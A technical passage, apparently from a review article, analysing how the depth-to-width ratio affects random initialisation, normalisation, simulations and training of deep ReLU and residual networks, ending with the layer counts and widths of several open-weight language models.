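Reusing one weight matrix at every layer replaces the depth-to-width ratio with a different quantity, which can be found in the linear case by counting paths. When a single Gaussian matrix with entries of variance $1/n$ is applied $L$ times, the mean squared length of the output is a sum over pairs of paths that use the same weights equally often. With fresh weights at every layer, the two paths must coincide, and the mean is 1. With one matrix, two different paths can use the same weights in a different order, so these pairs contribute too.

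Suppose a path visits neuron $u$, later $v$, later $u$ again and later $v$ again. It contains two separate stretches from $u$ to $v$, and swapping them gives a second path with the same weights. There are about $L^4/24$ ways to choose the four steps, and both returns happen with probability $1/n^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X] \approx 1 + \frac{L^4}{24\,n^2} + \dots$$

The correction depends on $L^2/n$, so it becomes large when $L$ is a few times $\sqrt n$, whereas fully connected networks have problems only at a depth of order $n$. At width 100 the correction reaches 1 after about 22 steps, and at width 10,000 after about 220 steps, where $L/n$ is only 0.022. Reusing weights also makes the average length grow, so He-type scaling no longer keeps it at 1.

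Convolutional layers also reuse weights, but only within a layer. Hanin and Rolnick note that their bounds still hold if the kernel sizes stay bounded, with the width replaced by the number of inputs to a neuron (channels times kernel size). A layer with 64 channels and $3\times3$ kernels counts as 576 wide in these bounds.

### Normalisation layers

Normalisation layers rescale the signal using statistics computed from that signal. They subtract its mean and divide by a measure of its size, and these two operations have different effects.

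Suppose each layer only divides an input's activation vector by its root mean square. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so in a network with zero biases this normalisation fixes the length of each activation vector without changing its direction. The squared-length ratio is therefore 1 in every draw of the weights. The angles between different inputs' activation vectors are unchanged, so deep networks align their inputs as quickly as they would without normalisation.

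Gradients still vary between random draws of the weights when the signal is divided by its length. After the division, a small change in the input matters only through the resulting change in the signal's direction. By the angle formula, the logarithm of that squared change has variance $8L/n$, compared with $5L/n$ for the unnormalised Jacobian. The number of active neurons affects the signal and the change alike, so it cancels, but the random variations in their lengths add up. Dividing by the length therefore makes the forward pass steadier but the relative size of the derivatives less predictable.

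Subtracting a mean changes the angles. Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation over the batch. In a very wide network with many unrelated inputs, ReLU outputs have a correlation of $1/\pi$, all of it due to their positive mean. Removing this shared part turns the correlation map into

$$\rho \;\mapsto\; \frac{f(\rho) - 1/\pi}{1 - 1/\pi}.$$

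A pair of inputs with correlation 0.3 now moves to 0.24 instead of 0.48, and the correlations of all pairs of distinct inputs drift towards 0, so the collapse no longer occurs. However, the division also stretches small differences. The slope of this map at $\rho = 1$ is $1/(1-1/\pi) \approx 1.47$, so the mean squared derivative grows by that factor per layer, or about $2 \times 10^8$ over 50 layers. The gradient explodes even at infinite width, where $L/n$ is zero, so extra width cannot prevent it. A skip connection around each normalised branch can prevent it if the branch is small, because each layer's Jacobian is then close to the identity.

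Hanin and Rolnick caution that batch normalisation averages over inputs, whereas the mean length grows or decays in the average over initialisations. Li and colleagues add that dividing all neurons by one constant doesn't change the ratio between the lengths of two inputs, however different they are, and that large outliers distort batch statistics. In fully connected networks, outliers are less of a problem than the variance of $X$ suggests, because much of that variance comes from a scale that all inputs share in a given initialisation, and a batch statistic measured in that initialisation removes it.

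## Simulations of untrained networks

The simplest test of the formulas is to draw a network's random weights many times, pass an input through the network each time, and compare the results with the predicted distribution. Sampling works at any depth and width, so it can measure the error of the limiting formulas in networks of ordinary size. It cannot show any effect on learning because the weights are never trained.

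### The distribution of the output

Noci and colleagues sampled plain ReLU networks of width 100, with 10,000 draws for each distribution, and increased the depth from 1 to 50. The output became less Gaussian as the depth grew, but its distribution stayed very close to the predicted product of a Gaussian and a log-normal scale, which depends only on $L/n$. They needed the simulation because their proof covers only the moments of the output, and nobody has shown that these moments determine this distribution.

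With 10,000 draws, an empirical distribution function is usually within about 0.014 of the true one. The gap between the output's distribution function and a Gaussian's is about $0.34\,L/n$ when $L/n$ is small, so it exceeds this sampling error once $L/n$ is above about 0.04, or four layers at width 100. At 50 layers and the same width, the gap is about 0.13.

*Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* tested the first-order expansion on a much shallower network, with two hidden layers of $n$ and $2n$ neurons and a single MNIST image as input. Across a million draws at each width, the output became less Gaussian as the network narrowed, and the expansion captured this change. The reciprocal-width sum is only $1.5/n$ here, so the test provides little evidence about deep networks.

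In *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, Li and colleagues sampled residual networks of width 100 with ten inputs, ten outputs and equal skip and branch coefficients, at depth-to-width ratios from 0.1 to 1. They plotted the logarithm of the squared output length. The infinite-width prediction was clearly off at a ratio of 0.1 and far off at 1, while their log-normal formula matched the samples closely. At infinite width, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.47, which comes only from having ten random outputs. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.83 at a ratio of 0.1 and 2.4 at a ratio of 1.

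The simulations then held the ratio of depth to width at 1 and increased the width. The error in the predicted variance of the logarithm shrank as $1/n$, the rate the theorem gives. The error in the mean shrank faster, as $1/n^2$. In a plain ReLU network at the same ratio, the second-order terms make both errors shrink only as $1/n$.

The agreement in the variance is stronger evidence than the agreement in the mean, because the predicted mean depends on a constant for hypoactivation (slightly fewer than half the neurons being on). Li and colleagues had no formula for this constant, so they estimated it from simulations, at about −0.88 for these coefficients. The formula for Balanced ResNets has no such constant, and its predictions fell within the simulation's 95% confidence intervals.

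Simulations also support the conjecture behind the formula for ordinary residual networks. In 200-layer networks of various widths, the share of the signal that survives the ReLU had a mean, variance and covariances close to those for a uniformly random direction. In networks with 50 layers of 50 neurons, hypoactivation settled to a constant level after the first few layers.

Two outputs of a finite network share a random scale, so their squares are correlated. The correlation approaches $\tfrac13$ as the ratio of depth to width grows. Samples at width 200 matched this prediction. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.16 at a ratio of 0.1, nearly half the limit.

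### Several inputs

In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li and colleagues simulated pairs of inputs with an initial correlation of 0.3 in 8,192 networks, each with 150 layers of 150 neurons. They compared the median correlation at each layer, and the whole histogram at the last layer, with the infinite-width map and with their recursion, which adds the finite-width terms.

The sampled correlations approached 1 faster than the infinite-width map predicts, and the recursion matched them much more closely. The map gives a single value of about 0.0017 for the gap $1-\rho$ at the last layer. The small-angle formula gives a typical gap of about 0.0004 at this ratio, and individual networks scatter around it by roughly a factor of six either way. Both values are so close to zero that the difference is visible only on a logarithmic scale.

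In shaped networks of the same size, the mismatch is visible on an ordinary scale. Li and colleagues left positive inputs unchanged and gave negative inputs a slope of $1 - 1/\sqrt n$. Without the noise, the correlation would rise from 0.3 to about 0.38 in every network. With it, their stochastic differential equation gives a median correlation of about 0.5 and puts a third of the networks outside the range from about −0.5 to 0.9. The sampled histogram matched the equation closely. At a ratio of 1, the infinite-width calculation therefore gives almost no information about the correlation in any one shaped network.

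Luther and Seung sent 100 random Gaussian inputs through random 50-layer networks to compare a pre-activation's mean over the data with its spread. They used 30 networks at each width of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. The sampled ratio of mean to spread rose towards its infinite-width value, about 9 at the last layer, as the width grew.

If differences in activation length between inputs cause the shortfall, convergence is slow, because these differences shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. A rough estimate based on this rate gives a ratio of about 7 at width 1,000 and 8 at width 3,000. The infinite-width prediction for this statistic would then be about a quarter too high even at $L/n = 0.05$.

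Luther and Seung also sampled two convolutional networks at initialisation, 30 times each. In ALL-CNN-C, an image classifier with nine convolutional layers, the ratio rose in every layer and ended higher than in a wide fully connected network, which they attribute to the final pooling layer. In U-Net, a network for segmenting images, the ratio rose faster than predicted up to about layer 12 and then fell. They attribute the rise to max-pooling layers and the fall to skip connections from early to late layers. The formula for fully connected networks therefore predicts the initial trend correctly but is wrong for the later layers.

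### Gradients and kernels

In simulations, batch normalisation makes gradients explode at a rate within 1% of the infinite-width prediction. Luther and Seung sent gradients back through 30 networks, each with 50 layers of 3,000 neurons. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the mean squared gradient grows by 0.383 per layer towards the input. They measured 0.381 with batch normalisation and 0.379 when they instead set the scales and biases once, at the start, to have the same effect. The networks' depth-to-width ratio of 0.017 is small enough for the infinite-width limit to work well.

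Arpit and Bengio (2019), in *The Benefits of Over-Parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks*, measured variation between inputs rather than between draws of the weights. They sent 2,000 random inputs through 10-layer ReLU networks with widths from 100 to 4,060. Under He initialisation, the activation vectors had about the same length as the inputs, with a small spread that narrowed as the width grew. This spread does not include the random scale that all inputs share in one draw of the weights. For 10 layers of 100 neurons, the log-normal law gives the length a standard deviation of about 35% between draws.

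In a second experiment, Arpit and Bengio built 20-layer networks and drew each layer's width at random between $1000-v$ and $1000+v$, for $v$ = 1, 200 and 500. For 1,000 pairs of inputs and output errors, they divided the length of each layer's weight gradient by the product of the input's length and the error's length. The quotient, which should be 1, was close to 1 with little spread for $v = 1$. As the widths varied more, it moved further from 1 and spread out more.

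The reciprocal-width sum cannot explain this result, because it barely changes, from 0.020 at $v = 1$ to about 0.022 on average at $v = 500$. The cause is more likely the weight variance. Arpit and Bengio set the variance to 2 divided by the number of neurons in the layer itself, which preserves the length of the forward signal but leaves the squared backward signal off by a ratio of two widths. The quotient in layer $\ell$ is therefore about $\sqrt{n_\ell/n_L}$, which can range from 0.58 to 1.73 for widths between 500 and 1,500. The experiment therefore shows an effect of uneven widths that does not come from random fluctuations and would persist if every layer were a hundred times wider.

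Guillen and colleagues compared their first-order correction with 100,000 sampled networks for the tangent kernel and a million for the kernel of pre-activations. For the tangent kernel, they report agreement from a width of about 20. This result is for the average kernel entry for two different inputs at the fourth layer of a GeLU network. At that width, three hidden layers give a depth-to-width ratio of 0.15.

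Their deepest ReLU simulations use the same ratio, with up to 30 layers of 200 neurons. Over 1,000 draws, the average kernel grew in proportion to depth at the He variance, grew exponentially above it and decayed exponentially below it. At this ratio, a single network's kernel has a standard deviation of almost 90% of its mean, but averaging 1,000 draws reduces the error to about 3%. At a ratio of 1, 1,000 draws would leave a nominal error of over 20%.

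### Where the infinite-width prediction fails

The depth-to-width ratio at which the infinite-width prediction becomes visibly wrong depends on the statistic. The table gives values from the finite-width formulas, assuming width 100 for residual networks and a small input dimension for the kernel.

| Statistic | Infinite width | $L/n = 0.1$ | $L/n = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $X$, plain ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
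| Largest gap between the output's distribution function and a Gaussian's, plain ReLU | 0 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the log squared output length, residual, ten outputs | 0.47 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| Correlation between two squared outputs, residual | 0 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of the tangent kernel divided by its mean, plain ReLU | 0 | 0.67 | 7.4 |
| Typical gap $1-\rho$ after 100 layers, plain ReLU | 0.0035 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 |

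Once the depth-to-width ratio reaches 0.1, statistics that measure variation between draws clearly differ from their infinite-width values. The typical correlation between two inputs is still within about 10% of its infinite-width value at that ratio, because depth alone causes most of the collapse. The mean of $X$ matches its infinite-width value at every ratio, so it can't be used to detect finite-width effects.

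### Why sample averages fall short

At large $L/n$, rare, very large values of $X$ account for most of its mean, so even an average over a few thousand networks is usually below the true mean of 1. The log-normal law predicts the size of this gap.

Let $v = 5L/n$ be the variance of $\ln X$ under that law. If each value of $X$ is weighted by its size, $\ln X$ is still Gaussian with variance $v$, but its mean is $+v/2$ instead of $-v/2$. Most of the mean of $X$ therefore comes from draws around $\sqrt v$ standard deviations above the centre of the original distribution of $\ln X$. At $L/n = 1$ this is 2.2 standard deviations, and draws at least that high are not rare. At $L/n = 5$ it is 5 standard deviations, and only about three in ten million draws are at least that high.

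In a sample of $N$ networks, few if any draws exceed the level $z_N$ that one draw in $N$ exceeds on average, measured in standard deviations. The draws below this level supply a share $\Phi(z_N - \sqrt v)$ of the true mean, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. A typical sample average is therefore about this size. For 8,192 networks, the number that Li and colleagues used for their histograms, $z_N$ is 3.67:

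| $L/n$ | True mean of $X$ | Typical average over 8,192 networks | Networks needed to reach about 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 1 | 0.21 | 45 million |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 billion |

The standard error is too small to reveal the problem, because it is computed from the same sample and so misses the same rare draws. At $L/n = 5$, a typical sample of 8,192 networks gives an average of about 0.09 with an apparent standard error of about 0.05. These figures suggest that He initialisation shrinks the mean squared activation by a factor of ten, but it keeps the mean exactly constant.

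Higher moments are much harder to estimate than the mean. Weighting by $X^k$ instead of $X$ moves the draws that matter most to $k\sqrt v$ standard deviations above the centre, so the $k$-th moment at a ratio $r$ is as hard to estimate as the mean at a ratio $k^2r$. The second moment at $L/n = 0.5$ is as hard to estimate as the mean at 2, and estimating the second moment at $L/n = 1$ would take tens of millions of networks. In the deepest networks that Noci and colleagues sampled, the kurtosis of the output is 34, and 10,000 draws would usually underestimate it. They compared distribution functions, which rare draws hardly affect.

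Averaging logarithms also avoids the problem. The average of $\ln X$ over $N$ networks has a standard error of $\sqrt{v/N}$, which is about 0.06 for 8,192 networks at $L/n = 5$, where the true average is −12.5. This is why the comparisons of the logarithm's mean and variance at a ratio of 1 in *The Future is Log-Gaussian* are reliable. The paper also compares the variance of a squared output with theory, which takes far more draws at large ratios.

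In very narrow networks, no feasible sample is large enough to estimate the mean. In the two-neuron networks of Kogler and colleagues, the typical activation length under He initialisation is about $4\times10^{-22}$ times the input's length after 60 layers. In their simulations at this width, they track the logarithm of the length and raise the weight variance so that the Lyapunov exponent is zero.

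## Training experiments

Several groups have trained networks of different depths and widths to test whether the depth-to-width ratio predicts which ones learn. The experiments use widely different optimisers, learning rates and numbers of steps, and these choices affect the results about as much as the ratio does.

### Five width patterns, one curve

In 2018, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST at a range of depths, with five patterns of hidden-layer widths:

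- layers alternating between 30 and 10 neurons
- a first half of 30-neuron layers, then a second half of 10-neuron layers
- a first half of 10-neuron layers, then a second half of 30-neuron layers
- 15 neurons in every layer
- 20 neurons in every layer

The experiments used He initialisation and stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of the data. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 and each batch had 1,024 images. Each data point is the average, over 100 runs, of the number of epochs a network needed to reach 20% test accuracy, with a limit of 100 epochs.

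At a given depth, the reciprocal-width sum $S$ is the same for every pattern except the last, 20 neurons per layer, where it is a quarter lower. At each depth, the networks with equal $S$ took about the same time to start learning, and those with 20 neurons per layer started sooner. With all five patterns, deeper networks took longer to start, and the five curves merged into one when Hanin and Rolnick plotted the time against $S$.

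The merged curve is good evidence for the theory because simpler measures of size, such as the number of neurons or weights, don't predict it. Networks that mix layers of width 30 and 10 have as many neurons as those with constant width 20, but they trained like the smaller networks with constant width 15. When the wide and narrow layers form separate blocks, the mixed networks have more weights between neighbouring hidden layers than the width-20 networks do, with an average of about 500, against 400 for width 20 and 225 for width 15. The order of the layers made no difference, as the theory predicts.

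The test only covers widths between 10 and 30, though, and the two constant widths differ by just a third. Replacing $1/n$ with $1/n^{3/2}$ in the sum would shift the curves relative to one another by about 10 to 26%. The experiment shows that narrow layers dominate the sum, but it does not determine the exact power of the width.

The experiment used only one learning rate, 0.01, so it does not show what caused the slowdown. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that random variation in the size of the updates outweighs the effect of the loss. But the learning rate may just be too low, because a deep, narrow network typically has a small signal and therefore small gradients. With 30 layers of 15 neurons, for example, $S$ is 2 and the log-normal median of the squared-length ratio $X$ is about 0.007. A higher rate would help if the updates were too small, but not if they were erratic.

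The 20% threshold is twice the accuracy of guessing, so the experiment measures when learning begins, not final accuracy. With about 59 steps per epoch, the limit of 100 epochs is about 5,900 steps. A network that has not reached the threshold by then may just be learning slowly.

### The same ratio at different depths

Jakub and Nica tested a different predictor, the angle between the activation vectors of two inputs. They trained 45 ReLU networks of various shapes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten runs for each. Each run lasted one epoch and used Adam at its default learning rate. For each shape, they calculated the angle that two orthogonal inputs should have at the last layer before training. Networks with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy.

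These results also include networks with the same ratio and different depths. The paper lists the accuracies in a different order from the shapes, but the parameter counts show which accuracy belongs to which network. The table gives some of the MNIST results, with a rough value of the typical gap $1-\rho$ before training, calculated from the small-angle formula.

| Network | $L/n$ | Typical gap $1-\rho$ | Test accuracy after one epoch |
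|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 30 layers of 100 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 88% |
| 15 layers of 30 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 91% |
| 40 layers of 75 | 0.53 | 0.009 | 47% |
| 20 layers of 25 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 89% |
| 40 layers of 50 | 0.8 | 0.006 | 52% |
| 10 layers of 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 72% |
| 30 layers of 30 | 1 | 0.007 | 79% |
| 50 layers of 50 | 1 | 0.003 | 24% |
| 30 layers of 15 | 2 | 0.002 | 31% |

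The ratio does not determine accuracy here. At $L/n = 1$ the accuracy ranges from 24% to 79%, and at 0.8 it is 89% with 20 layers and 52% with 40. The gap is a better guide to accuracy, because it depends on both the depth and the ratio. Every network in the table with a gap of about 0.02 or more reached at least 88%, except the one with 10 layers of width 10.

With 25 layers, increasing the width from 15 to 75 raised accuracy from 55% to 93%, but with 40 layers, increasing it from 50 to 75 made no clear difference (52% and 47%, with a standard deviation of over 12 points between runs). This fits the infinite-width theory, in which depth alone aligns the inputs.

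These results seem to contradict the earlier runs of Hanin and Rolnick in which 100 layers of 100 neurons began to learn sooner than 10 layers of 10. The learning rate probably explains part of the difference. When gradient descent trains the weights directly, larger networks have larger tangent kernels. For MNIST images, the average kernel of 100 layers of 100 neurons is roughly ten times that of 10 layers of 10, so the same learning rate changes the outputs about ten times as much per step. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of its gradient, so a rate that suits a small network can be too high for a deep one with many more weights. Neither experiment tuned the rate for each shape.

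Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues varied the width $n$ and depth $L$ separately, each from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They drew the weights from a Gaussian, a uniform or a two-valued distribution, and recorded the test accuracy after 500 steps of Adam. To predict this accuracy, they used the kurtosis of the output before training, which for Gaussian weights grows as $(1+5/n)^L$. In 330 runs each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with a large kurtosis did not train effectively.

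In this experiment, Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 could move a weight by at most about 0.05 in 500 steps, while the initial weights at width 10 have a standard deviation of 0.45. The result therefore shows which networks can improve while staying close to their random starting point.

Experiments at a single width can't separate the effect of depth from that of the depth-to-width ratio. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) reports training accuracy after ten epochs on a subset of MNIST for networks 300 neurons wide and 200 to 500 layers deep. The range of weight and bias variances that gave high accuracy narrowed with depth. Infinite-width theory also predicts this narrowing. In a ReLU network of any width, a weight variance 1% too high multiplies the mean squared activation by about 7 over 200 layers and by about 145 over 500.

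### Plateaus and adaptive optimisers

Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* that a higher learning rate is not enough to train a deep, narrow network, because the curvature of the loss vanishes along with the gradients. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, gradient descent can quickly leave a point with a tiny gradient, because the gradient grows with every step. In a network much deeper than it is wide, the loss around the typical starting point is nearly flat in every direction.

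Their simplest example is a network one neuron wide without activation functions. Suppose it has one training example with input and target both equal to 1, and all $L$ weights start at the same value $w_0 < 1$. While $w$ is small, continuous gradient descent follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx w^{L-1}, \qquad\text{so leaving the plateau takes about}\qquad t \approx \frac{w_0^{\,2-L}}{L-2}.$$

With $w_0 = 0.8$, this time is about 27 for 32 layers and about 16,000 for 64 layers. With 64 layers, the gradient starts below a millionth and grows to order 1 during training, so a learning rate high enough to compensate for the slow start would be far too high later.

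RMSprop, an optimiser closely related to Adam, avoids this problem by dividing each gradient by the root mean square of its recent values. On the plateau the gradient keeps growing, so it is always at least as large as this average. The weight therefore grows at a rate of at least 1 at any depth.

Orvieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 layers of 32 neurons on Fashion-MNIST, using He initialisation and ten random seeds. For each optimiser they chose the best learning rate from a grid between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-3}$. Stochastic gradient descent stalled, while RMSprop trained the network from the same flat region of the loss.

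In the appendix to *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods*, the same network, widened to 128 neurons per layer, also trained with stochastic gradient descent. This comparison is cleaner than most because the depth stayed the same and the learning rate was tuned. The extra width lowered the ratio from 4 to 1, which raises the median of $X$ from about 0.00003 to about 0.08. Both networks have strongly aligned inputs, since 128 layers are enough for that at any width, but this did not stop stochastic gradient descent from training the wider one.

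Their theorem states that He initialisation keeps both the mean and the median of the squared length stable if the width grows in proportion to the depth. The proof requires a small standard deviation, which is a strict condition. For a ReLU network, it guarantees a median above half the mean only when the width is at least about 22 times the depth. Under the log-normal law, a width of 3.6 times the depth is enough.

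In convolutional networks trained on images of $7\times7$ pixels, gradients vanished even when the number of channels grew in proportion to depth. The effect weakened when Orvieto and colleagues replaced the zeros that pad the edges of each image with pixels from the opposite edge. Zero padding is therefore part of the cause, and the depth-to-width ratio does not capture its effect. RMSprop could still train a 500-layer convolutional network without normalisation or skip connections, although the network heavily overfitted.

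### Lyapunov initialisation

Lyapunov initialisation, the method of Kogler and colleagues, changes the scale of the weights rather than the optimiser. It sets the weight variance so that the Lyapunov exponent is zero, which means the typical signal neither shrinks nor grows with depth. For leaky ReLU with a leak of 0.1, this variance is 33% higher than the He value at width 10 and about five times the He value at width 2.

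A zero exponent controls the typical length but not the spread between draws. With 100 layers of 10 neurons, individual draws can still be 30 or more times longer or shorter than the typical length. A variant called sampled Lyapunov initialisation draws several sets of weights before training and keeps the set whose average output length is closest to 1. The number of sets is proportional to $\sqrt L$. The standard deviation of the log length also grows as $\sqrt L$, so the chance that one draw lands within a fixed distance of the target falls as $1/\sqrt L$.

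#### MNIST with 100 layers of 10 neurons

Kogler and colleagues trained leaky ReLU networks with $L/n = 10$ on MNIST for 200 epochs, about 47,000 steps. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. For each initialisation they tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with 100 random seeds each.

All four Lyapunov variants (Gaussian or orthogonal weights, sampled or not) clearly beat Glorot, He and scaled orthogonal initialisation. Runs either did not train at all or ended above 85% on average, so better initialisation mainly made training more likely to succeed. Few runs passed 90%. The sampled variants were ahead after one and five epochs, but the unsampled ones did better later.

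The typical size of the activations explains the ranking well. The activation vector at the last layer is typically more than a million times shorter than at the start under He initialisation, and about $10^{21}$ times shorter under Glorot initialisation. Adaptive optimisers can't fully correct for signals this small, because they add a small constant (normally $10^{-8}$) to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so gradients far below that constant barely change the weights. This probably explains why RMSprop coped with a ratio of 4 in the experiments of Orvieto and colleagues, while AdamW did poorly with He initialisation at a ratio of 10.

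#### A polynomial with 60 layers of two neurons

In a more extreme test, Kogler and colleagues fitted the polynomial $x^5 + x^2 - x$ on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 using networks with 60 layers of two neurons each, a depth-to-width ratio of 30. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each initialisation. The table shows the median training loss over the best 80 of 100 seeds.

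| Initialisation | Step 500 | Step 2,000 | Step 7,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glorot | 3.27 | 3.02 | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| He | 3.22 | 3.17 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Scaled orthogonal | 3.20 | 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Lyapunov, Gaussian | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Lyapunov, orthogonal | 2.57 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, Gaussian | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, orthogonal | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

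With Glorot and He initialisation, the median loss stayed at about 3.19, which is the loss of a network that always outputs 0.75, the best constant. The failed networks had therefore learned only the average of the polynomial. Kogler and colleagues attribute the 3.19 loss to a network that always outputs zero, but such a network would have a loss of 3.75.

The medians may make He initialisation look worse than it was. The paper also gives an average test loss of 1.20 for its best 80 runs. If the median of 80 non-negative losses is 3.18, their average is at least 1.59, so the two figures can't come from the same losses at the same step.

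The advantage was smaller on a third task. Networks with 30 layers of two neurons, a ratio of 15, had to learn the gradient of the log density of three overlapping Gaussians in the plane. The average test loss was 4.88 with He initialisation, 3.82 with scaled orthogonal weights, 3.42 with the sampled Gaussian variant and 2.96 with the sampled orthogonal variant. Whatever the initialisation, layers of two neurons can represent only a limited set of functions of two inputs.

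### What rescaling fixes

Rescaling the weights changes the typical size of the signal but not the relative spread between draws, the angles between inputs or the ratio $L/n$. The networks with ratios of 10 and 30 failed under He initialisation but often trained after rescaling, so a high ratio does not by itself prevent training. Most of them had failed because the typical size of the signal shrank.

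The size of the signal at initialisation also does not determine on its own whether a network learns. In the polynomial network, scaled orthogonal weights typically shrink the signal by a factor of about $10^{14}$, yet the median run began to learn between steps 2,000 and 7,000. He initialisation shrinks the signal by more than $10^{21}$, and the median run had not begun to learn by step 10,000.

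The spread between draws still hurts training after rescaling. In the polynomial task, sampling reduced the final loss to about a third of its unsampled value. The harm is probably larger than the table shows, because the table leaves out the worst 20 seeds of each method, and Kogler and colleagues report that some unsampled draws start with enormous outputs. But on MNIST, sampling helped only in the first few epochs. AdamW evidently corrected a poor overall scale on its own in the remaining epochs.

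For networks with 100 layers of 10 neurons, the angle formula gives a typical angle between two inputs of less than 0.0001 radians before training, with or without rescaling. Some of these networks still exceeded 85% accuracy within 47,000 training steps, so this alignment did not prevent them from learning. However, it may well explain the low accuracies that Jakub and Nica measured after 600 steps.

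The leak matters most at very small widths. In a pure ReLU network, a layer of two neurons outputs only zeros for a given input with probability $\tfrac14$. The chance that a signal passes through 60 such layers is about 3 in 100 million, and larger weights cannot restore the signal once it is zero. With 100 layers of 10 neurons, the chance that at least one layer outputs only zeros is about 9%, so most pure ReLU networks of that shape could benefit from rescaling.

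The benefit of orthogonal weights may also depend on the leak. Orvieto and colleagues found that orthogonal weights kept gradients stable in deep linear networks but quickly gave exact zeros in ReLU networks. Kogler and colleagues used networks that still pass a small signal for negative inputs, and found that orthogonal weights did better than Gaussian ones on the polynomial.

Rescaling makes these networks trainable, but most of those with 100 layers are still less accurate on MNIST than a linear classifier, which reaches about 92%. Some of this shortfall in accuracy must come from the narrow layers rather than the initialisation, since all the information about a digit has to pass through ten numbers.

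The ratio may also affect final accuracy in a way the overall scale does not explain. In Matveev and colleagues' tanh networks, test accuracy fell as the ratio rose, even though they matched the learning rate to each draw's kernel.

### Starting near the identity

A deep, narrow network can avoid the problem if its initial weights are not random. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, using up to 100 layers at width 10 and up to 500 layers at width 200, which gave maximum depth-to-width ratios of 10 and 2.5. They compared five random initialisations, including He, Glorot and orthogonal, with the deterministic method ZerO, which sets most of the weight matrices to the identity.

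All five random initialisation methods failed in the deepest networks, but networks initialised with ZerO trained at the same depths and widths. An identity matrix followed by a ReLU leaves non-negative activations unchanged, so a ZerO network initially behaves like a shallow one. Its success shows that a large $L/n$ is a problem because of the long product of random matrices.

However, the comparison puts the random methods at a disadvantage. Each run had only 500 steps, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ at width 10 and $10^{-5}$ at width 200. The weights in the wider networks could therefore move by at most about 0.005, compared with an initial standard deviation of 0.1 under He initialisation. Kogler and colleagues trained their networks for about 90 times as many steps, and many of those with 100 random layers of 10 neurons did train.

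Residual connections with small branches also keep each layer near the identity. Hanin and Rolnick trained residual networks on MNIST, with 100 runs per point. Each branch was a single layer of five neurons. When every branch had scale 1, the average squared length grew exponentially with the number of branches, and deeper networks took longer to start learning or failed. When the $\ell$-th branch had scale $b^\ell$, with $b$ equal to 0.9, 0.75 or 0.5, this average levelled off and the networks started learning more easily. With $b = 0.5$ the tenth branch has a scale of about 0.001, so part of the advantage is that most of the later branches contribute almost nothing at the start.

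Zhang and Hayou tested the ratio more directly by training linear residual networks with every branch scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. They used a synthetic regression task and the two-class HIGGS task. In some runs, depth and width grew together at fixed ratios $L/n$ between 0.05 and 2. In others, they fixed one at 12,288 and varied the other. Over the first 15 training iterations, the difference between the outputs and their limiting values shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with width and approached a rate of $1/L$ with depth. Adding depth at a fixed width therefore brings these networks closer to the limit, whereas it takes a plain fully connected network further away.

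## Depth and width in networks that are used

Large language models have depth-to-width ratios of around 0.01. Even a plain ReLU network with that ratio would vary little between random initialisations. Language models also have a different architecture, which changes what the ratio means.

### Six open-weight language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nearly all language models are Transformers, which represent each token by a vector of $n$ numbers called the residual stream. Each of a Transformer's $L$ layers adds the outputs of two residual branches to this vector. The attention branch brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward branch processes each token separately.

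Anyone can look up a model's depth and width once its developers release the weights. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, lists both for GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, and *GLM-5* (2026) lists them for GLM-5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the width of its two models, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives their layer counts. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives both numbers for Kimi K3, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same layer count from the released configuration file.

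| Model | Year | Layers $L$ | Width $n$ | $L/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 24 | 2,880 | 0.008 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 61 | 7,168 | 0.009 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 36 | 2,880 | 0.013 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 78 | 6,144 | 0.013 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 0.013 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 92 | 5,120 | 0.018 |

(The GLM models have one more layer for predicting several tokens at once, which the table leaves out.)

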